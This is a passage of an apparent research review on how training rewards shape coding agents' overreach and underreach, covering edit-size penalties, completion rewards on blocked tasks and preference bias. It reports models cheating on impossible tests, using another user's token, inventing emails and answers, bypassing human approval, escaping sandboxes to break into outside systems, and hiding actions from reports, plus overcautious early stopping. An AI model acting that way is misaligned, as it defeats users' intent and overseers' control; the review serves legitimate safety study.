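Goel and colleagues also tried to remove unneeded code from finished patches without using the official tests, which users wouldn't have. In a self-audit, they showed a model its own patch, or in some cases one from a closely related model, and asked it to justify each block of code and drop any it couldn't justify. Under the stricter check, 66% of the blocks it dropped were unneeded, but it dropped only 36% of all the unneeded blocks. Of the patches that lost code, 98% still passed.

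The models could partly recognize their own overreach. When asked to defend their patches, they dropped 41% of the blocks that departed from the developer's behavior but only 15% of those that matched it, although neither kind was needed to pass the tests.

The alternative was automatic pruning, which removed a block whenever the agent's own tests and the repository's existing tests still passed without it. This found 67% of the unneeded blocks, but fewer than half of the blocks it removed were unneeded, and only 89% of the patches still solved the task. It could also be used on only 2,495 patches, because most trajectories contained no test command that the researchers could rerun reliably.

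Pruning deletes any code that the tests don't require, so it can remove needed code, whereas a test-based reward can let unneeded code through. Most of the needed blocks that pruning deleted implemented behavior that no available test exercised. In the date example, pruning would remove the handling of spaces if the agent had tested only the empty string. Goel and colleagues suggest cleaning the example trajectories used for fine-tuning in a similar way, so that models don't learn to write unneeded code, but they didn't test this.

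### Patches that pass but maintainers reject

Tests miss much of what maintainers, the people responsible for a project, care about. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, measured this gap in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). It asked four maintainers of three open-source Python projects to review 296 pull requests (proposed code changes) written by AI models, without telling them which changes came from models and which from people.

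Maintainers don't always agree with each other, so METR also gave them 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted, and they approved 68% of these. Relative to that baseline, the models' approval rate was still about 24 percentage points below their pass rate on the tests. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the passing patches.

The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some patches passed the tests written for the reported problem but didn't properly solve it. These are cases of underreach if the agent could have done better. Others broke unrelated code, which is overreach that the pass-to-pass tests had missed. A third group had poor code quality, which includes both verbose code and code that doesn't follow a project's conventions. METR didn't separate patch size from these categories, so it's unclear from its results how many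 patches were rejected for changing too much.

The agents were also at a disadvantage because each had a single attempt and could not respond to a reviewer, whereas human contributors normally can. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems. However, the review was lenient in one way, since METR told the maintainers to overlook missing tests. The newest model in the sample was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and later models may do better.

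## Rewards that count the size of the edit

Tests give a narrow patch and a sprawling one the same score, so several research groups have made the reward depend on the size of the edit. This requires a standard for how large the edit should have been and a penalty for exceeding it.

### Bugs with a known smallest fix

Zhu, Lim and Kan planted bugs in 400 Python functions with working solutions from BigCodeBench, a programming benchmark. They made one or two small changes to each function, such as flipping a comparison or shifting an index by one, and kept it only if the changes made its tests fail. Their standard is the smallest known fix, which is to undo those changes. Half of the fixes edit a single token. None touches more than two lines, and the functions average about ten.

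Excess edit distance compares the model's repair with that fix. Call the buggy code $C$, the known fix $G$ and the model's repair $M$. The distance $d(X, Y)$ is the smallest number of token insertions, deletions and replacements that turns $X$ into $Y$, divided by the number of tokens in the longer of the two. The excess is

$$E = d(M, C) - d(G, C)$$

Suppose `parse_date` has 90 tokens and the one-line fix adds 10, so the fix has a distance of 10/100, or 0.10. A model that adds the same line and 28 more tokens of input checks has a distance of 38/128, or about 0.30, and an excess of about 0.20. The frontier models that Zhu and colleagues tested had an average excess of 0.195 on their passing repairs.

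To check the measure, three experienced developers compared 100 pairs of passing repairs without knowing which models had written them. When a majority found one repair easier to review, that repair had the smaller excess 95% of the time. In a separate audit of 100 repairs with high excess, 79 contained unnecessary edits, 17 were valid alternative fixes, and four were unclear.

### What the extra code does

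Five frontier models produced 530 passing repairs with an excess of 0.5 or more. GPT-5.5 labeled these repairs, and each could have several labels. About 64% added broad validation or fallbacks, and 63% solved the task again from scratch instead of repairing the existing code. When Zhu and colleagues left out GPT-5.5's own repairs, the share with added validation or fallbacks fell to 53%, and the share solved from scratch rose to 70%.

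About a third of the repairs changed what the function returned or did. In one case, a program stored CPU measurements as one JSON record per line. GPT-5.5 fixed the bug but also made the program write a single JSON array instead. The tests passed, though other software that reads the file line by line would probably break.

These models can often make smaller edits when a user asks for them. Zhu and colleagues added a clause to the request asking the model to keep as much of the original code as possible. Excess fell in all 50 model settings, from an average of 0.195 to 0.131, and the pass rate rose by 2.3 points. With GPT-5.5 at high reasoning effort, excess fell from 0.299 to 0.159.

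More reasoning had no consistent effect. With the plain request, it slightly reduced excess for most of the models compared. With the added clause, it helped Grok 4.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 but made DeepSeek V3.2's edits larger. Larger models did not reliably make smaller edits either. In one family, excess rose from 0.108 in the 14-billion-parameter version to 0.127 in the 32-billion-parameter version.

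Asking for small edits can also make a model fix fewer bugs. Ke and colleagues asked GPT-4 for minimal changes to buggy Verilog code. The share of its repairs that were both correct and no larger than the known fix rose from 2% to 22%, but its overall pass rate dropped from 70% to 56%. Gemini 2.0 Flash improved on both measures with the same instruction.

### Subtracting the excess from the reward

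For their training experiments, Zhu and colleagues used Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and 4,141 programs with between one and ten planted bugs each. The model made 16 attempts at each program. The reward for an attempt was

$$r = \begin{cases} 0.1 - E & \text{if it passes} \\ -0.2 & \text{if it fails} \end{cases}$$

On types of bugs that the training hadn't included, the model trained with a reward for correctness alone passed 73.5% of the time, and its passing repairs had an average excess of 0.189. With the full reward, it passed 78.2% of the time, with an average excess of 0.050. Adding a second penalty, for extra branches and nesting, worked much less well and left the excess at 0.151.

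Under this formula, a passing repair with an excess of 0.3 scores −0.2, the same as a failure, and one with a larger excess scores lower than a failure. In the `parse_date` example, a working patch reaches an excess of 0.3 with 50 unneeded tokens, or about five extra lines, each as long as the fix.

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a difficult bug. Two pass, but only by rewriting much of the function, so each has an excess of 0.5 and scores −0.4. The other six fail and score −0.2. The GRPO formula gives the passing attempts an advantage of about −1.73 and the failing ones about +0.58. A correctness-only reward would give the same attempts +1.73 and −0.58, so the size penalty flips the sign of each advantage and trains the model toward the failing attempts.

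More generally, if a kind of patch passes with probability $p$ and has an excess of $E$ when it does, its expected reward is

$$-0.2 + p(0.3 - E)$$

When $E$ is above 0.3, a more reliable patch has a lower expected reward than a less reliable one. The model would do better to return the buggy code unchanged, which always scores −0.2. Returning it unchanged would be underreach if the model could have repaired the bug.

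The reward also favors risking failure to keep a patch small. Most users would prefer a patch that always works but has an excess of 0.15, yet it scores −0.05, while a minimal patch that works 60% of the time has an expected reward of −0.02.

There's no sign that this happened in the experiments, since the pass rate was higher with the full reward than with correctness alone. But every test bug had a fix of a line or two, so the model rarely had to choose between a large repair and none.

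### Did correctness-only training enlarge the edits?

The gap between 0.189 and 0.050 shows that the penalty reduces over-editing. To tell whether training on correctness alone increased it, we also need the untrained model's excess. Zhu and colleagues report 0.089 in an appendix, which at first suggests that correctness-only training doubled the excess.

However, the untrained model's excess of 0.089 comes from an easier test with one bug in each program, whereas the main test had one or two. Models trained with the full reward had an excess of 0.024 on the one-bug test and 0.050 on the main test. For models fine-tuned on their own smallest repairs, the figures were 0.061 and 0.107. If the untrained model's excess were larger on the main test by a similar ratio, it would be about 0.16 to 0.19, close to the 0.189 after correctness-only training. This is a rough estimate, because the trained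 models in the two tests also had different training data.

Another result suggests that correctness-only training may have left over-editing roughly unchanged. When training with the full reward could adjust only a very small set of added weights, the model still had an excess of 0.166 on the main test. The untrained model probably started at least that high.

The evidence for an increase comes from Ke and colleagues, who made before-and-after comparisons for Python and a smaller model as well as for the Verilog runs described earlier. The table shows the share of correct repairs that were no larger than the known fix, calculated from their results. PRepair is their method with an edit penalty.

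| Model and language | Untrained | Correctness only | With edit penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters, Python | 63% | 43% | 86% |
| 7 billion parameters, Python | 70% | 53% | 90% |
| 3 billion parameters, Verilog | 74% | 39% | 71% |
| 7 billion parameters, Verilog | 64% | 12% | 99% |

Correctness-only training lowered the share in all four cases. The effect also carried over between languages. After correctness-only training on Python, a model's pass rate on Verilog fell from 57% to 49%, and the share of all its repairs that were both correct and minimal fell from 36% to 11%.

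It isn't clear why the two groups' results differ. They used different models, training problems and measures of size.

### Examples, preferences and rewards

Zhu and colleagues also tried to teach small edits without reinforcement learning. In ordinary fine-tuning, the model learned to reproduce the known fixes. In a second version, it made eight attempts at each bug and learned from the three smallest that passed. Preference optimization taught the model to favor the smallest passing attempt over the largest. The table compares these methods with reinforcement learning using the full reward. The last column gives the change on LiveCodeBench, a test of general programming ability.

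| Method | Pass rate, familiar bug types | Pass rate, new bug types | Excess, new bug types | General coding, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on known fixes | 93.2% | 45.8% | −0.008 | −14.9 |
| Fine-tuning on own smallest repairs | 78.2% | 78.0% | 0.107 | −6.9 |
| Preference optimization | 75.2% | 78.7% | 0.092 | −4.6 |
| Reinforcement learning | 80.2% | 78.2% | 0.050 | +0.6 |

Fine-tuning on the known fixes taught the model to undo the kinds of bugs it had seen. On new kinds of bugs, its patches stayed tiny, but more than half failed. Its score for excess editing looks excellent only because the measure leaves out failed patches.

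Preference optimization has a different weakness, which is that its labels contain no information about correctness because both repairs in each pair pass. When Zhu and colleagues repeated the comparison with one bug per program, preference optimization reduced excess from the untrained model's 0.089 to 0.013, but the pass rate fell from 74.5% to 64.0%. Reinforcement learning reduced excess to 0.024, with a pass rate of 75.3%.

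Fine-tuning can do better if it separates the code to keep from the code to change. *PAFT* (Yang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) lines up each buggy program with its corrected version and finds the tokens they share. During training, errors on those tokens count twice as much as errors on the others, so the model learns to copy working code by default.

Yang and colleagues tested this on Defects4J, a collection of real bugs from Java projects. Their 6.7-billion-parameter model solved 8.3% of the bugs when all tokens counted equally, and its working patches changed an average of 111 characters. Doubling the weight on shared tokens raised the solve rate to 10.1% and cut the average change to 81 characters. At four times the weight, the solve rate fell back to 8.2% and the average change grew to 107 characters. They think the heavier weight made the model learn more about copying and less about the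 repairs.

Models trained with a size penalty also make smaller edits when fixing real bugs. Zhu and colleagues trained their models on planted Python bugs, then tested them on single-method bugs from Defects4J. The 4-billion-parameter model's excess fell from 0.114 to 0.060, while its pass rate barely changed, from 7.4% to 7.0%. The 14-billion-parameter model's excess fell from 0.105 to 0.074, and its pass rate went from 14.9% to 14.5%. The models solved too few bugs for these results to show much about difficult repairs.

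### When a large change is necessary

A size penalty could discourage large changes that a task needs, and how serious this risk is depends on what the reward compares the edit with. A fixed penalty per changed line would count against every large repair, including the correct ones. Zhu and colleagues avoid this by subtracting the size of the known fix. If the known fix rewrites half the function, a repair of the same size is not penalized. But the reward still penalizes a valid solution that is longer than the known one.

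Ke and colleagues don't use a known fix in the reward. They compare each correct attempt with the other correct attempts at the same bug:

$$R = 1 - \beta\,\sigma(z)$$

Here $z$ is the number of standard deviations by which the edit is larger than the group's average correct edit, and $\sigma$ converts $z$ to a number between 0 and 1. An incorrect attempt scores 0. If a bug needs a large change, every correct attempt will be large, and the penalty depends only on how their sizes compare with each other.

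The penalty also applies only when enough of the group passes, so the model can first learn to repair a difficult bug with a patch of any size. In the best setting, that threshold is 80% and $\beta$ is 0.05. A correct repair then always scores at least 0.95, so the model rarely gains by accepting a lower chance of success for a smaller patch.

Stronger penalties reduced the number of successful repairs. In the best setting, the 7-billion-parameter model passed 91.2% of the Python tasks. Raising $\beta$ to 0.25 lowered this to 88.8%. With $\beta$ at 0.2 and the threshold at 50%, the pass rate was 85.1%, below the 89.8% from training on correctness alone.

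### A reward for changing nothing

The clearest evidence of underreach comes from *CROCODIL* (Zhong, Thimmaiah and colleagues, 2026). Models often edit code written by other models, and in this study four open models changed such code more than their own in 14 of 16 pairings, though only seven of the differences were statistically significant. The researchers then trained Olmo 3 7B, which edited the most, on tasks from real changes to projects written in Rust.

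The CROCODIL reward multiplies a score for similarity by a score for execution:

$$R = \frac{1}{1 + 0.33\,D_m/D_h} \times (0.2\,b + 0.4\,p_{\text{old}} + 0.4\,p_{\text{new}})$$

The size of the model's edit, $D_m$, combines the numbers of characters and lines changed. The size of the developer's edit, $D_h$, is calculated the same way. The value of $b$ is 1 if the code builds and 0 otherwise. The last two terms are the share of previously passing tests that still pass and the share of previously failing tests that now pass.

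The execution and similarity scores are multiplied, so a broken program scores zero, however small the edit. But the execution score gives partial credit. If the original code still builds alongside the rest of the developer's change, a model that returns it untouched gets 0.2 for the build and 0.4 for the old tests. Its similarity score is almost 1, so its total is nearly 0.6. A completely successful edit of the developer's size scores only 0.75, and one that changes about 40% more characters and lines than the developer's scores about 0.6, no better than returning the code untouched.

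After training, the model returned the code unchanged in 19.9% of its outputs. All of these were failures, because Zhong and colleagues had removed every task where the original code already passed the new tests. They suggest that the model became more willing to leave code alone when it didn't know how to make the change, so some of the failures reflect a lack of ability. On code written by Qwen3.5, the untrained model passed an average of 12% of the tests on tasks where the trained model left the code unchanged, compared with 23% on the others.

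The trained model also skipped some easy work. In one task, it only had to replace the error type `LexError` with `Reject`. The untrained model did this correctly, but the trained one kept the old type and made an unrelated change. Zhong and colleagues found that the trained model often failed to update a renamed identifier throughout the code, which they attribute to the similarity score. The formula doesn't fully explain this behavior, since code with an outdated name often fails to build and then gets no reward.

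Overall, the training still helped. The share of tasks that passed every test rose for code written by four of the five models, and for Qwen3.5's code it rose from 16.9% to 19.1%. The average edit to Qwen3.5's code shrank from 413 characters to 233, but this average includes failed and unchanged outputs. On tasks solved both before and after training, the average edit shrank from 93 characters to 74, and for code written by Olmo 3.1 32B it did not shrink.

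Giving no reward until at least one new test passed would remove the incentive to return the code unchanged. Zhong and colleagues didn't test this, so it's unclear how many of the unchanged outputs it would prevent.

### Beyond single functions

All of these methods except PAFT trained models to write out a complete function, so a model could over-edit just by failing to copy the old code exactly. A coding agent in a repository usually writes only the lines it wants to change, so large rewrites may already be less common there. Ke and colleagues argue that their method should suit this setting, but they didn't test it.

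The little evidence on whole repositories is discouraging. Vaughan (2026), in a blog summary of a paper on a method called RECAP, reports that PRepair and another function-level method, AdaPatcher, do badly on them. RECAP shrinks a patch after the agent has written it, reportedly without reducing correctness. This secondhand account doesn't settle whether a size reward designed for repositories would also fail.

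The designer of such a reward would have to decide which changes to count. Penalizing added tests, the most common extra edits in Goel and colleagues' SWE-bench patches, would push the agent to stop writing them. Exempting test files would solve that problem, but the agent could then add unneeded tests without penalty.

Edit size is also a poor measure of some of the worst overreach. The agent that repaired builds at LinkedIn learned to delete validation code. Deleting a check can be a smaller edit than fixing the fault it detects, so a reward for small patches could even have encouraged the deletion.

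## Completion rewards and blocked tasks

An agent sometimes finds that the permitted way of doing a task doesn't work. It may lack a permission, a tool may be broken, or the task may depend on a file that doesn't exist. Most users would want the agent to stop and report the problem, but a reward that counts only completion scores that report the same as any other failure.

### The arithmetic of a blocked task

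Suppose an agent in training must fix `parse_date` and open a pull request, but the developers forgot to give it access to the project's account. Another person's access token is on the agent's machine. The agent can report that it has no access or try a workaround, such as using that token without permission. The grader awards 1 if a correct pull request appears and 0 otherwise.

In a GRPO group of eight attempts, the agent reports the block in five and tries a workaround in three, one of which succeeds. The successful workaround gets an advantage of about +2.65, as any single success in eight would, and each of the other seven attempts gets about −0.38. Training discourages the five honest reports exactly as much as the two failed workarounds. The three workarounds average +0.63.

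Because reporting that a task is blocked earns no reward, a workaround with any chance of success has a higher expected reward, as long as extra steps aren't penalized.

If no workaround can satisfy the grader, all eight attempts score zero, so the task rewards neither overreach nor stopping. The agent then relies on habits learned from other tasks. Persistence is right in many of those, because a download may fail twice and work the third time, or a missing file may turn up in another folder. An agent may plausibly carry this persistence over to blocks it should respect, but that is an inference from how training works.

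### Credit for reports and penalties for workarounds

Developers can encourage reporting by giving it partial credit or deducting points for workarounds. The table shows the advantages for the same eight attempts under each scheme.

| Reward scheme | Report | Successful workaround | Failed workaround | Average workaround |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completion only | −0.38 | +2.65 | −0.38 | +0.63 |
| 0.5 credit for a report | +0.21 | +1.88 | −1.46 | −0.35 |
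| 0.5 deduction for any workaround | +0.21 | +1.88 | −1.46 | −0.35 |

The last two rows are identical because GRPO depends only on reward differences within a group, and both schemes raise the reward for reports by half a point relative to workarounds. In both, the successful workaround still gets a large positive advantage. Training discourages workarounds only because most of them fail. If a more capable agent succeeded in two of its three tries, workarounds would again score higher than reports on average.

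More generally, let $b$ be the credit for a report, $w$ the chance that a workaround succeeds, $k$ the deduction for trying one, and $d$ the chance that the grader notices it. Training favors reporting when

$$b > w - dk$$

If reports earn no credit and the grader applies a 0.5 deduction to workarounds only half the time, a workaround still has an expected reward of about 0.08, which is more than a report earns. Training would also favor the workarounds that the grader tends to miss.

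Credit for reporting a block can teach an agent to underreach on tasks that only look blocked. Suppose a tool has failed temporarily, and an agent that keeps trying by permitted means succeeds 40% of the time. If completion earns 1 and every report of a block earns 0.5, the agent does better to stop. A deduction for workarounds doesn't create this problem, because neither retrying nor stopping breaks a limit.

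Developers can avoid the problem by rewarding a report of a block only when the block is real, as long as they know which tasks are blocked. If the agent can't tell for certain, let $q$ be the chance that the block is real, $p$ the chance that permitted effort succeeds if it isn't, and $b$ the reward for a correct report, where completing the task earns 1. Stopping has the higher expected reward when $qb > (1-q)p$. If $p$ is 0.8 and $b$ is 0.5, the agent should stop once $q$ exceeds about 62%. If $b$ is 1, the threshold falls to about 44%. In both cases, the agent gains from checking whether the block is real before it gives up.

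If a model never stops at an obstacle, it will never be rewarded for reporting one, so developers may first need to fine-tune it on examples of good reports.

### Anthropic's tests on impossible tasks

Anthropic's February 2026 *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6 describes two tests in which the intended solution doesn't exist. In the first, the model works on impossible coding problems until it gives up or cheats. Anthropic ran this test once with minimal instructions and once with instructions not to hard-code test cases and to say if the task was infeasible. The table shows how often each model cheated.

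| Model | Minimal instructions | Told not to cheat and to report problems |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53% | 20% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30% | 23% |

On other difficult coding problems that had tempted earlier models to cheat, both Opus models cheated 0% of the time. Anthropic had chosen those problems from the kinds it uses in training, whereas the impossible ones were unfamiliar. Good behavior on familiar problems evidently doesn't guarantee that a model will stop when no honest solution exists. The prompt's effect also shows that the models could often have reported that a task was impossible. Anthropic notes that many of the impossible tasks are badly underspecified, so some of the cheating under minimal instructions may reflect confusion about what counted as a solution.

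The second test covered what Anthropic calls overly agentic behavior, in which a model takes unapproved actions to solve a problem in ways the user didn't intend. The model operated ordinary desktop software, which Anthropic had altered so that the task couldn't be done as intended. When Opus 4.6 was asked to forward an email that wasn't in the inbox, it sometimes wrote the email using invented information and sent it. When it was asked to tag an issue in a repository that didn't exist, it created the repository and the issue.

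Opus 4.6 did this more often than earlier Claude models, and did so even when the system prompt discouraged it. But Anthropic had also planted more blatant opportunities to cheat in the same tasks, and Opus 4.6 took them slightly less often than Opus 4.5 did. In a separate set of more than 100 coding scenarios, it was also more careful about destructive actions than Opus 4.5. Overreach in one setting is therefore a poor predictor of overreach in another.

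Anthropic's staff saw a case much like the pull-request example while trying out Opus 4.6. Someone asked the model to open a pull request, but it wasn't logged in. It found an access token that it knew belonged to another user and used it without asking.

Anthropic also had another model review several hundred thousand transcripts from Opus 4.6's training. Over-eager behavior was among the most common concerns in the transcripts from reinforcement learning. This doesn't show that the reward favored the behavior, since a transcript can contain a workaround that earned no reward. Anthropic cautions that many of these behaviors were still changing when the transcripts were recorded.

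### Later Claude models

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.8 (May 2026) reports a similar desktop test, in which the correct response to a blocked task was to tell the user and wait for instructions. Opus 4.8 was less overeager than every earlier Claude model under every system prompt that Anthropic tried, and a prompt that discouraged workarounds further lowered its rate of overeager behavior.

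Anthropic doesn't attribute this improvement to a particular change in training. It did remove training that had taught Opus 4.7 business skills and resistance to hostile agents, after finding that this training contributed to dishonesty and other misaligned behavior. In a simulated retail business, Opus 4.8 didn't repeat Opus 4.7's misconduct, but it made less money because it fell for more scams and negotiated worse deals. That was a different test, so the result doesn't explain why Opus 4.8 stops more often at blocked tasks.

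Some early users of Opus 4.8 complained of underreach, saying that it hesitated, stopped early, asked unnecessary questions, and sometimes told them to go to bed. Anthropic warns that such feedback doesn't always match its measurements. Still, a model that learns to stop at real blocks could also learn to stop at imaginary ones, and it would if training rewarded every report of a block.

A harness can also make stopping difficult. In one session, a second model judged whether Opus 4.8 had finished and told it to keep going while tests were failing. Opus 4.8 concluded that the failing tests didn't reflect the quality of its work, but it looked for a way to get the judge's approval instead of reporting the disagreement. In about 0.1% of its training episodes, Opus 4.8 had also speculated about satisfying a grader in ways that departed from the task's purpose.

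Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, published in June, describes a broader audit in which an investigator model probed Sonnet 5 in about 2,900 simulated sessions. Sonnet 5 ignored explicit constraints and took reckless actions less often than Sonnet 4.6. But Anthropic also found that it tended to bypass human approval, for example by creating other agents to approve its work. Outside users reported that Sonnet 5 used workarounds when someone had deliberately withheld a tool.

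During Sonnet 5's training, Anthropic saw a clear increase in invented information, especially when a task didn't supply enough to solve it. In one example, a user wanted the price of three water heaters from online catalogs and asked for only the dollar figure. Sonnet 5 had no tools for looking it up. It acknowledged this in its reasoning but still answered $8,400.

A completion reward could encourage such guesses, because a guess has some chance of matching the expected answer, unlike an admission of ignorance. Anthropic doesn't give the scores for these attempts, so this is an inference. The instruction to reply with only a number may also have discouraged the model from explaining the problem.

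### OpenAI's more persistent model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods. When it met a technical restriction, it often kept trying, sometimes by looking for ways to act outside its permitted environment, whereas earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user.

In one case, OpenAI told the model to post its results only to Slack, but the instructions for the public benchmark it was working on called for a submission on GitHub. The model spent an hour getting past the restrictions on outside access and then made the public submission. Earlier models had given up on that step, which was what OpenAI wanted in this case.

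OpenAI paused access to the model and turned incidents like this one into new tests. It had found that its models got worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, so it trained this model to remember them. OpenAI says the model then stayed aligned for longer, but it gives no rates from before or after the training.

OpenAI also added a monitor that can pause a session when the agent seems to be crossing a limit. When the company replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the missed ones to be minor. It then restored limited access and reported no serious breaches over the next several weeks. Because OpenAI had changed both the model and the monitoring, this result doesn't show how much the training contributed.

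A model may also cross a limit because it has forgotten it, even if training never rewarded workarounds. Rewarding the model for reporting blocks wouldn't fix that, since it has to remember the limit to recognize that it is blocked.

### Training and the 2026 incidents

The most direct evidence that training rewarded workarounds comes from OpenAI's investigation of a July 2026 incident. During internal tests of hacking ability, OpenAI's agents escaped their isolated environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces part of this behavior to the training of the research model mainly responsible.

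During one training run, the agents increasingly searched for hidden files and tested the limits of their tools. OpenAI says that training then reinforced this behavior, which "may have contributed" to what the model did later. In one training task, an agent that was supposed to recreate a software package copied the original instead and received a high reward. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents probed more when the intended tools were missing or broken, and that some of the unintended methods earned positive rewards. The pull-request example has the same conditions, but OpenAI doesn't say how much the rewards contributed.

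Some of the tasks were blocked by accident. OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes a training task in May that required an agent to complete a spreadsheet using online files. The agent had no internet access, so the task was effectively impossible. The agent kept looking for a solution for a long time and tried unsuccessfully to get outside access.

The July tests also contained many tasks that may have had no solution. Before the incident, none of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks (about 22%), but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other during the incident. OpenAI considers the lack of a safe way to stop working on difficult tasks a key cause of the behavior, and says its agents rarely gave up. The 93% figure is weaker evidence of a trained reluctance to stop than it looks, since agents naturally spend longer on tasks they can't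 solve and so have more to discuss.

Some agents kept working for days after finding the right answer. They believed the grader would also check how they had found it. It didn't, so the extra work couldn't have raised their scores. This suggests that an agent may overreach to meet a requirement that doesn't exist.

A smaller case occurred in a training task in June. According to Tom's Guide's *An OpenAI agent questioned whether stealing crypto was ethical*, which summarizes an OpenAI report, an agent needed tokens for a test cryptocurrency network and couldn't get them the intended way. It spent tokens from someone else's account and left this out of its final report. The tokens had no monetary value, but the agent had no permission to use them. The article doesn't mention whether the attempt earned a reward.

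### Other explanations

Misconfigured environments gave the agents the opportunity to overreach, and they may also affect how an agent interprets a block. An agent that often encounters accidental faults has some reason to treat the next restriction as another fault. Opus 4.8 tried to get around a network restriction in fewer than 0.01% of the responses that Anthropic monitored, and in one case it reasoned that the restriction might be misconfigured.

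Another explanation is that OpenAI's models ran in the July tests without the cyber safeguards, system prompts and automatic reviews that its products use. This helps explain why nothing stopped the agents sooner. It explains less about why they tried, although a system prompt might have stated limits that they would have followed.

The instructions may also have encouraged persistence. An agent in a test of hacking ability is supposed to break into something, which makes it harder to infer what is off-limits. But unclear scope can't explain every case. OpenAI describes a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which the prompt listed several systems as out of scope. Agents still exceeded the scope in 19 events. Two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rest involved another company's models. The institute had turned on internet access and turned off GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber safeguards.

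None of these explanations fits Anthropic's desktop tests very well. The tasks were deliberately impossible, but they involved ordinary work such as forwarding an email, and Opus 4.6 overreached even when its instructions discouraged it. That makes a trained habit more likely, though not necessarily one learned from completion rewards. To isolate the reward's effect, a developer could train two copies of a model on the same blocked tasks and give only one credit for reporting the block. Testing both on new tasks, including some that only look blocked, would show whether the credit reduced overreach and whether it also taught the model to give up too soon.

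## Preference judgments that favor thoroughness and initiative

Some of what users want from an agent, such as readable code or a useful report, has no automatic test. Developers therefore also train on preference data. If the people or models comparing two outputs tend to favor the one that does more, training can teach the agent to do more than the user asked.

### How a slight preference becomes a habit

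The formula that turns two reward-model scores into a predicted preference is called the Bradley-Terry model, after the two researchers who published it in 1952. It can also run in reverse. If judges prefer output $a$ to output $b$ with probability $P$, the best-fitting gap between the scores is

$$r(a) - r(b) = \ln\frac{P}{1-P}$$

Suppose judges compare 100 pairs of patches for bugs like the one in `parse_date`. One patch in each pair contains only the fix, and the other also adds input checks to neighboring functions. In 20 pairs the extra checks prevent a real crash, and judges choose the fuller patch in 15 of them. In the other 80 pairs the checks achieve nothing, and judges choose the fuller patch in 40. The fuller patch therefore wins 55 times out of 100.

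A reward model that could distinguish useful checks from useless ones would add $\ln(15/5)$, or about 1.10 points, to a patch's score for useful checks and nothing for useless ones. If it can't, the best fit adds $\ln(55/45)$, or about 0.20 points, to the score of every fuller patch. It therefore rewards useless checks even though the judges had no overall preference for them.

Suppose a GRPO group contains four narrow patches and four fuller ones that all pass the tests and are otherwise equally good. The reward model scores the fuller patches 0.20 higher, so the standard deviation is 0.10 and the advantages are +1 for the fuller patches and −1 for the narrow ones. A gap of 2 points would produce the same advantages, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. In practice, other differences between the attempts make the push toward fuller patches much weaker, but it still adds up over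 many groups.

A penalty for drifting from the reference copy limits how far this goes. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, give the standard formula for the model that best balances reward against drift:

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ is the reference copy's probability of producing output $y$, and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. A lead of 0.20 multiplies the odds of a fuller patch by $e^{0.20/\beta}$. If the reference copy writes fuller patches half the time, the share rises to 88% when $\beta$ is 0.1 and to 99% when $\beta$ is 0.04. Training may stop before it reaches this point, but a 55% preference among judges can in principle lead the model to write fuller patches almost every time.

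### Length in early preference training

Real preference data also showed a slight preference for longer answers. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on three datasets, then used the reward models to train a 7-billion-parameter language model with PPO, a reinforcement learning method.

| Preference data | Longer answer preferred | Correlation of reward with length | Average answer before and after training | Reward gain not due to length |
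|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open questions, human ratings | 55.7% | 0.72 | 100 to 230 tokens | 2% |
| Technical questions, upvotes | 59.6% | 0.55 | 203 to 257 tokens | 53% |
| Chat, synthetic labels | 63.1% | 0.67 | 59 to 94 tokens | 27% |

The last column comes from comparing answers of similar length before and after training. On the open questions, answers of a given length scored barely higher after training, so nearly all of the gain came from longer answers. The same dataset had the weakest preference for length and the strongest correlation between length and reward.

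Singhal and colleagues trace this to the way reward models learn. The models' predictions remained uncertain for most pairs of answers. Most of their confident predictions, and most of their confident mistakes, favored the longer answer. In the patch example, the reward model likewise relies on a visible feature because it can't detect the reason for the judges' choices.

They also replaced the reward model with a formula that depended only on how close an answer came to a target length. Language models acting as judges preferred the resulting answers to the original model's 56% of the time on open questions, compared with 58% for ordinary preference training. On chat, the figures were 64% and 63%. The judges may have favored length, but that can't fully explain the results, because the longest of eight answers from the original model won only 48% of the time on open questions and 52% on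 chat, even though those answers were longer still.

*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) measured the bias in a model judge directly. In AlpacaEval, GPT-4 Turbo judges a model's answers to 805 instructions against those of a baseline model. The baseline model beat its own ordinary answers 64.3% of the time when told to give as much detail as possible, and 22.9% of the time when told to be concise.

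Their correction fits a regression that predicts the judge's choice from the model's identity, the difference in length and the difficulty of the instruction. It then sets the length difference to zero and recalculates the win rate. After the correction, the win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6% under the same two instructions. The correction also raised the rankings' correlation with human votes on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models, from 0.94 to 0.98, though that improvement falls just short of conventional statistical significance.

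### Newer judges often punish padding

Developers have since tried to remove the preference for length from their reward models, and have sometimes overcorrected. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on grade-school math problems. Each problem came with an incorrect answer, a correct answer of similar length and a padded version of the correct answer, which averaged 477 words instead of 171. The oldest reward model scored the correct answer above the incorrect one more reliably when the correct answer was padded. Several newer ones did so less reliably, sometimes scoring a short wrong answer above a long correct one.

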